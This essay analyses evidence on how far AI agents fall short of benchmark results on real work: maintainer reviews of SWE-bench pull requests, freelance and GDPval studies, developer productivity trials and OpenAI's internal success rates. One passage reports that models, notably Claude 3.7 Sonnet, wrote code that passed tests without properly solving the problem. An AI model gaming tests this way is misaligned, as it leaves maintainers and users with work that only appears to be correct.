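METR's staff don't decide what goes into these projects, and one model on 18 tasks is a small sample. In March, METR (2026) improved on both the reviewers and the sample size with a study of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the newest from the second half of 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

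On average, the models passed the benchmark's tests on 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have merged their work on only about 21%. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any code that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed pull requests covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests.

Some of the refusals reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Lee points out that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment shrinks the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 35 percentage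 points to 24, but roughly half of the code that passed the tests is still not good enough to merge.

The adjustment is sensible, but it could err in either direction. It assumes that every rejection of a human solution was a mistake, and that maintainers would mistakenly reject good AI work equally often. If maintainers also accept some bad work by mistake, dividing by 0.68 makes the agents look better than they are. The comparison could also make them look worse, because people had probably revised most of the human solutions after a reviewer commented, while each agent had one attempt. METR says better prompting might fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the gap is a fixed limit on what agents can do.

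The size of the gap depends only moderately on how METR calculated it. Its growth over time is much less certain. In the table, a positive number in the last column means acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Way of calculating | Average gap, in percentage points | Difference in yearly improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for refusals of human work | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
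| No adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| No adjustment, counting work rated over 80% of the way to mergeable | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Adjusted, only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

In scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than test scores, though the estimate is noisy. METR calls the evidence for slower improvement weak, which seems right. The study does not show that real usefulness is falling further behind benchmarks.

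For each refusal, the maintainers gave one main reason, which was that the change did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality. How often they gave each reason varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. They accepted little more of Claude Opus 4's work than of 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced working solutions that they refused only for poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

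So the later Anthropic models increasingly did what the issue required but fell short on standards it didn't include. The study provides little evidence about coherence either way, because the human solutions changed only about 17 lines of code on average. An agent has little chance to lose track of a goal in a job that small. The solutions in the 2025 study averaged more than 500 lines, so that study is a better test of coherence despite its tiny sample.

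### From a rejection rate to a time horizon

Converting the gap into a shorter time horizon requires an assumption about how refusals vary with task length. The adjusted gap in the maintainer study is a fall from 56% to 32%, or about 1.0 in log-odds. METR's fitted curves fall by about the same amount when a task gets three times longer. If human review lowers an agent's log-odds of success by that much at every task length, the agent's 50% horizon under review will be about a third as long as the one based on tests.

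If reviewers instead rejected about 43% of passing work at every task length, the agent would have to pass the tests 88% of the time to have half of its work accepted, and its 50% horizon would be about a tenth as long. It would have no 80% horizon, because reviewers would accept only 57% of its work even if it passed every test.

With time horizons doubling every four months, human-judged horizons would be about seven months behind the published ones under the first assumption and about 13 months behind under the second. This is only an illustration, since SWE-bench issues are not METR's tasks and the maintainers judged older models. But it suggests that a large gap between the two horizons can amount to a fairly short delay if human-judged success improves at the same rate.

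METR has a plausible explanation for why the two might improve at different rates. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and is easiest to use where a program can check them. Models should then improve fastest on whatever tests cover. METR adds that the gap may be temporary if language models become good enough judges to supply useful rewards for messier work. It also saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, so those abilities could be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

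Even an AI system with no employer to satisfy might need to meet some of these standards. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that future agents will organise software differently and have less use for human conventions, because good tests, documentation and readable code become more useful as a project grows. An agent that works for weeks also has to build on what it wrote in the first few days. Brittle code with no tests could hinder its own goal, so missing a standard early might lead to a failure of coherence later. Neither study ran long enough to show whether this happens.

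### Freelance projects and professional documents

Outside software, results vary greatly between studies. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. An agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

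A month earlier, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had published *GDPval* (2025), in which models did far better. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the files needed to do them. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's output as good as or better than the expert's about 48% of the time.

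GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in about 39% of the GDPval comparisons but met the standard on under 2% of the freelance projects, so a difference between models does not explain the contrast. GDPval tasks take a person about seven hours on average, and many end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects instead require an agent to produce and check video, sound or three-dimensional designs. As with METR's computer-use results, poor tools and weak vision could account for much of the low freelance score.

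GDPval also leaves less for the model to work out. The instructions specify what to produce and the relevant files are attached, so the model does not have to find out what the client needs. When OpenAI's researchers shortened the instructions and left out context, GPT-5 did worse, which is consistent with the experiments with missing information. The judging differs too, because a model can win a GDPval comparison with an imperfect document if the expert's is worse, whereas an evaluator for the Remote Labor Index has to decide whether a client would accept the finished project.

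The freelance results contain more possible failures of coherence than the coding studies. The most common fault was poor quality, which affected nearly half of the deliverables, and much of that was probably due to a lack of skill. But more than a third were incomplete or malformed, and about one in seven had parts that did not match, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. An agent that submits a fraction of the requested video has either given up on the goal or failed to check whether it reached it. However, an agent that can't see its own drawings properly would make some of the same mistakes even if it kept track of the goal, so the counts are only a loose upper limit on failures of coherence.

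These results describe agents from late 2025 and should not be taken as the current level of performance. The gap between the two benchmarks remains informative, because the same model looked close to an expert on one and almost useless on the other. A single percentage for "professional work" therefore depends mostly on which kind of work the researchers chose.

### Judging research

Research is a harder case because part of the job is deciding what would count as a good result. METR's November 2026 update on AI research abilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for this judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

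Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile if the bar means that METR would use the design. They are compatible if the bar is a lower standard of competence, or if the claim about usefulness is about the designs as submitted and the rating is about a model's general level. Newsroom America doesn't define "useful" or "the bar", so the two results can't be assumed to measure the same thing. The safest reading is that the best models have improved noticeably in a year, but METR's staff still did not find their designs useful.

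An agent can produce a poor evaluation design without losing coherence. It could work steadily towards a finished design and still choose a question that nobody needs answered, or miss a flaw that an experienced evaluator would spot. The final verdict alone is not enough to distinguish these cases from one where the agent strayed from the assignment.

The result on the philosophical task is easier to interpret. Models fell short of human performance, but scoring an argument is a short task that gives them little chance to lose track of a goal, so the shortfall reflects their judgement rather than their coherence. METR (2026) had used what is probably the same task, under the name Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. The task draws on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Those ratings are matters of opinion,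 so a model's score is less reliable than a score on a coding test. Matt Putz, who contributed to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Another METR experiment combined an objective measure with a human opinion. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 of labour at METR's assumed wage, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

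The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many were not very original. This is a much better reception than the SWE-bench maintainers gave to older models, but the standard is also looser, because an idea that could in principle be added may still need a lot of work. Human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the work requires persistence. The newer agents' modest gains suggest that they could keep pursuing a clear numerical target through some failures. Their main weakness here seems to have been a shortage of good new ideas.

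*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closest to an ordinary research project. In its two case studies, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Two rejections are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out the many practical steps of a project and still not produce research that specialists accept. Completing all the engineering is evidence of some coherence, and the authors may have rejected the results for the same reason that maintainers reject working code. But it is harder in research than in software to tell whether an agent lost track of the goal or fell short of a standard. A programmer who forgets the documentation can still have satisfied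 the written request, while a researcher who runs a sound experiment that doesn't answer the question has missed the goal, even if every step was competent and the work never stopped.

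## What do field studies of developers show?

The maintainers and clients who rejected agents' work were judging work the agents had done alone. Most developers instead give an agent part of a job, read what comes back, correct it and sometimes take over. Field studies measure how much working this way changes the developer's speed or output, an effect researchers call uplift.

### METR's trial of early 2025

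Earlier trials had found large speedups, but on artificial tasks. In one that reported a 56% speedup, developers wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI also helps experienced developers with their ordinary work. The trial, run for METR, lasted from February to June 2025, so the tools it tested are now well out of date.

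Sixteen developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects took part. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bug fixes and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so nobody could tailor a task to its assignment. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could not use generative AI.

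The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. METR measured the effect as a relative change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

METR's regression estimated that AI slowed the developers by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The plain ratio of the averages gives a 34% slowdown, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the regression corrects for that. Sixteen developers is a small sample and the interval nearly reaches zero, so the trial is better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of exactly 19%.

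Almost everyone had expected a large speedup.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developer believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work does not fully explain why.

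### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, using interviews, subsets of the data and 84 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. They warn that the subsets are too small for firm conclusions about any single reason.

One of the five reasons for the slowdown is over-optimism, since developers who believe AI is saving them time have little reason to stop using it when it isn't. Another is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most said they made major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The other three reasons concern the projects, which were large and complex, depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI did not use, and were very familiar to the developers.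 The slowdown was greater on the tasks that developers knew best.

That last finding matters for comparing the trial with time horizons, because METR times its benchmark tasks with people who have never seen the project. A maintainer can skip much of the reading and searching that a newcomer has to do, so an agent could save a newcomer hours on a task and still slow the maintainer down.

The evidence was mixed or missing for these nine:

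| Possible reason for the slowdown | What METR found |
|---|---|
| The study led developers to overuse AI | Some said so, but they slowed down about as much as the others |
| The tasks were unrepresentative | Developers called them standard but rather short |
| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, but those who reported doing extra work slowed down less |
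| Developers chose the order of tasks after the coin flip | Some bias is possible |
| Developers gave up speed for ease | Some found work with AI less effortful, and most kept using Cursor |
| First drafts were worse and needed more revision | Time spent after review differed little |
| Developers used the tools badly | Those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over 30 to 50 hours |
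| Waiting for the AI | It took up 4% of their time |
| The tools got too little out of the models | Better methods existed, but earlier studies that found speedups had not used them either |

METR could largely rule out an unfamiliar editor as the cause of the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%. It found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Outdated models, unfinished tasks, how developers reported their time and the choice of statistical method did not explain the slowdown either.

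Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows developers down in general. They thought that people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code might well have gained a lot from it.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

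METR describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which means 18% less time, or working about 1.22 times as fast. Some secondary accounts have taken the phrase literally and reported a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the follow-up, corrects posts that made the opposite mistake of treating the 18% as an established productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR does not trust either estimate.

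The main reason is that the developers and tasks that AI would help most were often missing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

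Randomisation can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because they do so before the tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven and 50% on the other three. The average saving across all ten is 18.5%. If the developer holds back those three, even a perfectly run trial of the other seven will show a saving of only 5%.

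Some developers also dropped tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers dropped the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones would understate how long work takes without AI, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

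METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates could be. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to gauge roughly how large the error could be. The estimated time saving was 6% across all developers, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the sample was missing and resembled these high-gain cases, TFD gets about 20%. TFD chose the assumptions to favour a large speedup and does not offer the result as a best guess. But nobody can rule out a larger effect from the submitted tasks alone, since the missing ones could be quite different.

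Developers probably got faster between early and late 2025, but the trial provides little evidence of how much. METR's plans for a redesign included running shorter trials with higher pay, assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, and giving everyone the same task. Assigning developers instead of tasks would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the assignment, but it would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

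### Transcripts, surveys and a fixed task

METR also tried methods that don't ask anyone to give up AI. In February, it analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during January (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

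METR regards these factors as a soft upper bound on real uplift. On the 34 examples used to check the model, the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding but gains nothing in four hours of meetings is 2.5 times as productive over the day. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, the staff member would not have done about three and a half without it.

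METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents retrospectively estimated the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found that developers took longer with AI but believed they were faster. The two studies used different populations and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial is a good reason not to take the newer self-reports at face value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

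METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, is a pilot of the fixed-task design. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, also from Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI, and nobody has to work without it. But the study compares two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. The task is also clean, with a number to improve, much like the tasks on which benchmarks already show rapid progress.

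### Twice as many pull requests

Company records cover a far larger amount of ordinary work than any of these trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

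Not all of that rise is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own record before adopting AI, and with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. Developers may have learned to use the tools well, but the models also improved over the same months, and productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods attribute too much of the rise to general changes over time, but they are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size.

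Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on only about one more day a month.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat. Over the same period, the company came to handle 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The fairly steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality because people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The flat reversal rate is better evidence because reversals happen after a change is merged, but it doesn't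 capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

The 85% figure is also compatible with METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of agents' working code, because these developers could fix an agent's code before submitting it and many of the changes then faced a more lenient check.

He and colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, so the age of the code may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

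### From written code to released software

A pull request is still only a step towards usable software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works with them. Autonomous agents work on an assigned task until they finish it. Because so many people now use AI privately, current non-users make a poor control group. The study therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

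| What developers produced | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI can write the same function at greater length. But the gains also shrink from commits to releases: commits rose by 180%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, stages of production that still depend on people. Somebody has to decide what to build, check that the parts fit together and approve the result.

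Their model combines the output of one stage with the human effort that the next stage needs. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, comes out at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With equal weights on the two inputs (an assumption for illustration), the formula is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the input from the earlier stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI doubles A and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies A by ten, output rises by 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code would not raise it further. After the first doubling, almost all further gains have to come from more human effort or from AI taking over the later stage as well.

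Releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain many more features than it used to and still count as one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or people need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for business customers or for themselves.

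Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

The revisions suggest that some of the delay probably came from faults in what the agents had written, not just from the amount of work to review. At their own company, however, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge but did not go through more rounds of revision. A slow review can therefore result from the agent's mistakes or the reviewer's workload, and the balance seems to vary between firms.

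### What uplift can tell us about autonomy

None of these studies measures the AI's coherence, because a developer remembers the purpose of the project, notices when the AI has strayed from it and decides what to do next. Uplift depends on how well the developer and the AI work together and on how much of the developer's attention the AI's work needs.

Suppose an agent can finish half of a developer's two-hour tasks alone, and the developer has to do the other half from scratch. If explaining a task and checking the result takes 70 minutes, trying the agent first takes 130 minutes on average (70, plus half of 120), which is 8% slower than working without it. If explaining and checking takes 20 minutes, the average with the same agent falls to 80 minutes, and the developer saves a third of the time.

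A slowdown among developers using AI doesn't show that an agent would fail alone. In some of the projects from METR's first trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution. The developers in the trial had to produce work their projects would accept, and they could already do it quickly themselves.

A speedup also doesn't show that an agent can sustain a goal. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, although it only suggests the next piece of code and doesn't follow a plan. Doubling the number of pull requests is also weak evidence. The median pull request at the company in He and colleagues' study changed 61 lines, so a developer could double their count by giving the agent many small jobs and keeping track of the larger plan themselves.

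The figures for autonomous agents are a closer measure of coherence. Adding these agents raised the cumulative gain in commits from 140% to 180%, and the agents made the additional commits themselves. But people still assigned the tasks and reviewed the results. In METR's transcripts, the staff member with the largest time savings averaged at least 2.7 agents running at once. Nobody can watch three agents closely, which suggests that each worked for some time without help. The other six staff members averaged between 1.1 and 1.6, and the averages don't show how long any agent worked before it needed correcting.

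An AI working without permission would not have to wait for a reviewer, but it would also lose the reviewer's corrections. If Chen and Stratton are right about revisions, the rise in releases is held to 30% partly by people's limited time and partly by limits in the agents' own work. An agent working alone would then escape only the limit on people's time, so it would not get the full 180%.

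## How long are the tasks agents finish alone inside AI companies?

Companies that build AI can measure how often an agent finishes a real task with nobody correcting it, which developer trials leave out. Their researchers use agents throughout the day, and the companies can review the sessions. OpenAI published success rates for its own researchers' tasks in September 2026 and updated them on 18 November, and Google DeepMind has released a similar chart. On one reading of these figures, agents are reliable only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

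### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, covers tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents. That group includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. All of these task lengths are estimates, unlike most of METR's original ones.

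OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks are probably messier than the rest, because it is hard to tell whether an agent succeeded when the user didn't define success. The remaining tasks, like those in benchmarks, tend to be easier to check, so the success rates may be too high. OpenAI also dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. That minimum is low, since a success rate of 46% from 50 sessions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

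In September, a task could count as a success even if the researcher had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures are for unattended success, where the agent finished with no human intervention after the first instruction. This test is stricter but sometimes unfair, because a researcher may step in to add a fact they forgot to mention or to change what they asked for, as well as to correct a mistake.

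The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also updated its methodology in November. The two reports therefore don't form a single series, and some details of the September method may have changed.

### What agents finished alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update with the same main title, gives these estimated rates of unattended success:

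| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had said in September that it now had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because OpenAI claimed only that the system can do such work with someone directing it, not that it can reliably finish a three-day task alone.

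The kind of work made a large difference. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more, for technical questions and for environments, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of task | Unattended success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
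| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Broader categories varied less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

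Agents do best at monitoring, which means watching for trouble over a long period, and worst at inference code, which demands exact engineering and knowledge of a particular system. This suggests that missing skill or knowledge causes many of the failures. If agents mainly failed by losing track of what they were doing, monitoring should be one of their weaker tasks. But monitoring is also easy when nothing goes wrong, and a task can take a person hours of mostly waiting without requiring many decisions.

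The usage figures are also a poor measure of coherence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Those 46 or so hours of agent time could come from four agents working for more than 11 hours each or from hundreds of short jobs. With that much agent time, people cannot be watching most of the work closely as it happens.

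Someone usually has to check an agent's work afterwards. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of those mistakes, agents succeed unattended less often than the published rates suggest.

### Fast growth or near stagnation

We can estimate a time horizon from the two time bands if we assume that METR's logistic curve also describes OpenAI's tasks. The estimates below are illustrative, and OpenAI did not publish these horizons.

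If each band's typical length is its geometric midpoint, the shorter band's is 2.83 hours (170 minutes) and the longer band's is 5.66 hours, twice as long. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 in the shorter band and −1.90 in the longer one, a drop of 0.69 for each doubling of task length. At that rate, the log-odds rise by the 1.21 needed to go from 23% to 50% success when the 170-minute length is halved 1.74 times, to about 51 minutes. Two more halvings give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes.

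In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of only 0.46 per doubling in task length. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, but an 80% horizon three doublings lower, at about 16 minutes.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is close to the roughly four months on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, a doubling time of about 19 months. Both results come from the same four percentages. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than on the shorter ones (2.9-fold), so the fitted curve became flatter. A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon, and this cancelled most of the gain at 80%.

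The 50% horizon is more trustworthy than the 80% horizon. October's 50% horizon is just below the midpoint of the shorter band, but its 80% horizon is less than an eighth of that midpoint, far from either data point. Small errors in the success rates therefore change the 80% horizon much more.

| Success rates used (2–4 hours, 4–8 hours) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March: 23%, 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
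| October: 46%, 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if the rates were 48% and 33% | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| October, if the rates were 44% and 37% | 1.6 hours | 3.5 minutes |

An error of two percentage points in each band, in opposite directions, is enough to change the estimate from near stagnation to rapid growth or a steep decline. Each band would need about 2,400 sessions for a margin of error of two points, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be far better evidence about the 80% horizon than this extrapolation.

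### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that benchmark charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The Google figure comes from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing.

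Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one taken directly from OpenAI's data because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The two-band fit also gives 16 minutes, but without the adjustment, so the agreement is partly coincidence. Naam mentions no such adjustment for Google, which could account for some of the difference between the two companies.

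Naam estimates the benchmark horizons with a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of about 8.8 hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, and 6.2 hours, 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and finds that its forecast for this point was more than 100 times too long. He acknowledges that the forecasters have since updated it and that they had expected a considerable gap between benchmark times and real ones.

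A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. The horizon inside OpenAI will reach today's benchmark level in about two years if it doubles every five months, or in nearly eight years if it doubles every 19 months. The growth rate therefore matters more than the size of the gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because he finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

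The two-band fit supports his view that the gap is widening, over a slightly longer period. A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4 times in seven months. Measured against that growth, the gap inside OpenAI widened by a factor of 2.6 at 80% success but only 1.3 at 50%. Because the larger figure depends on the fragile 80% estimate, the evidence that real work is falling far behind is much weaker than the evidence that it is behind.

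### Where the factor of 33 comes from

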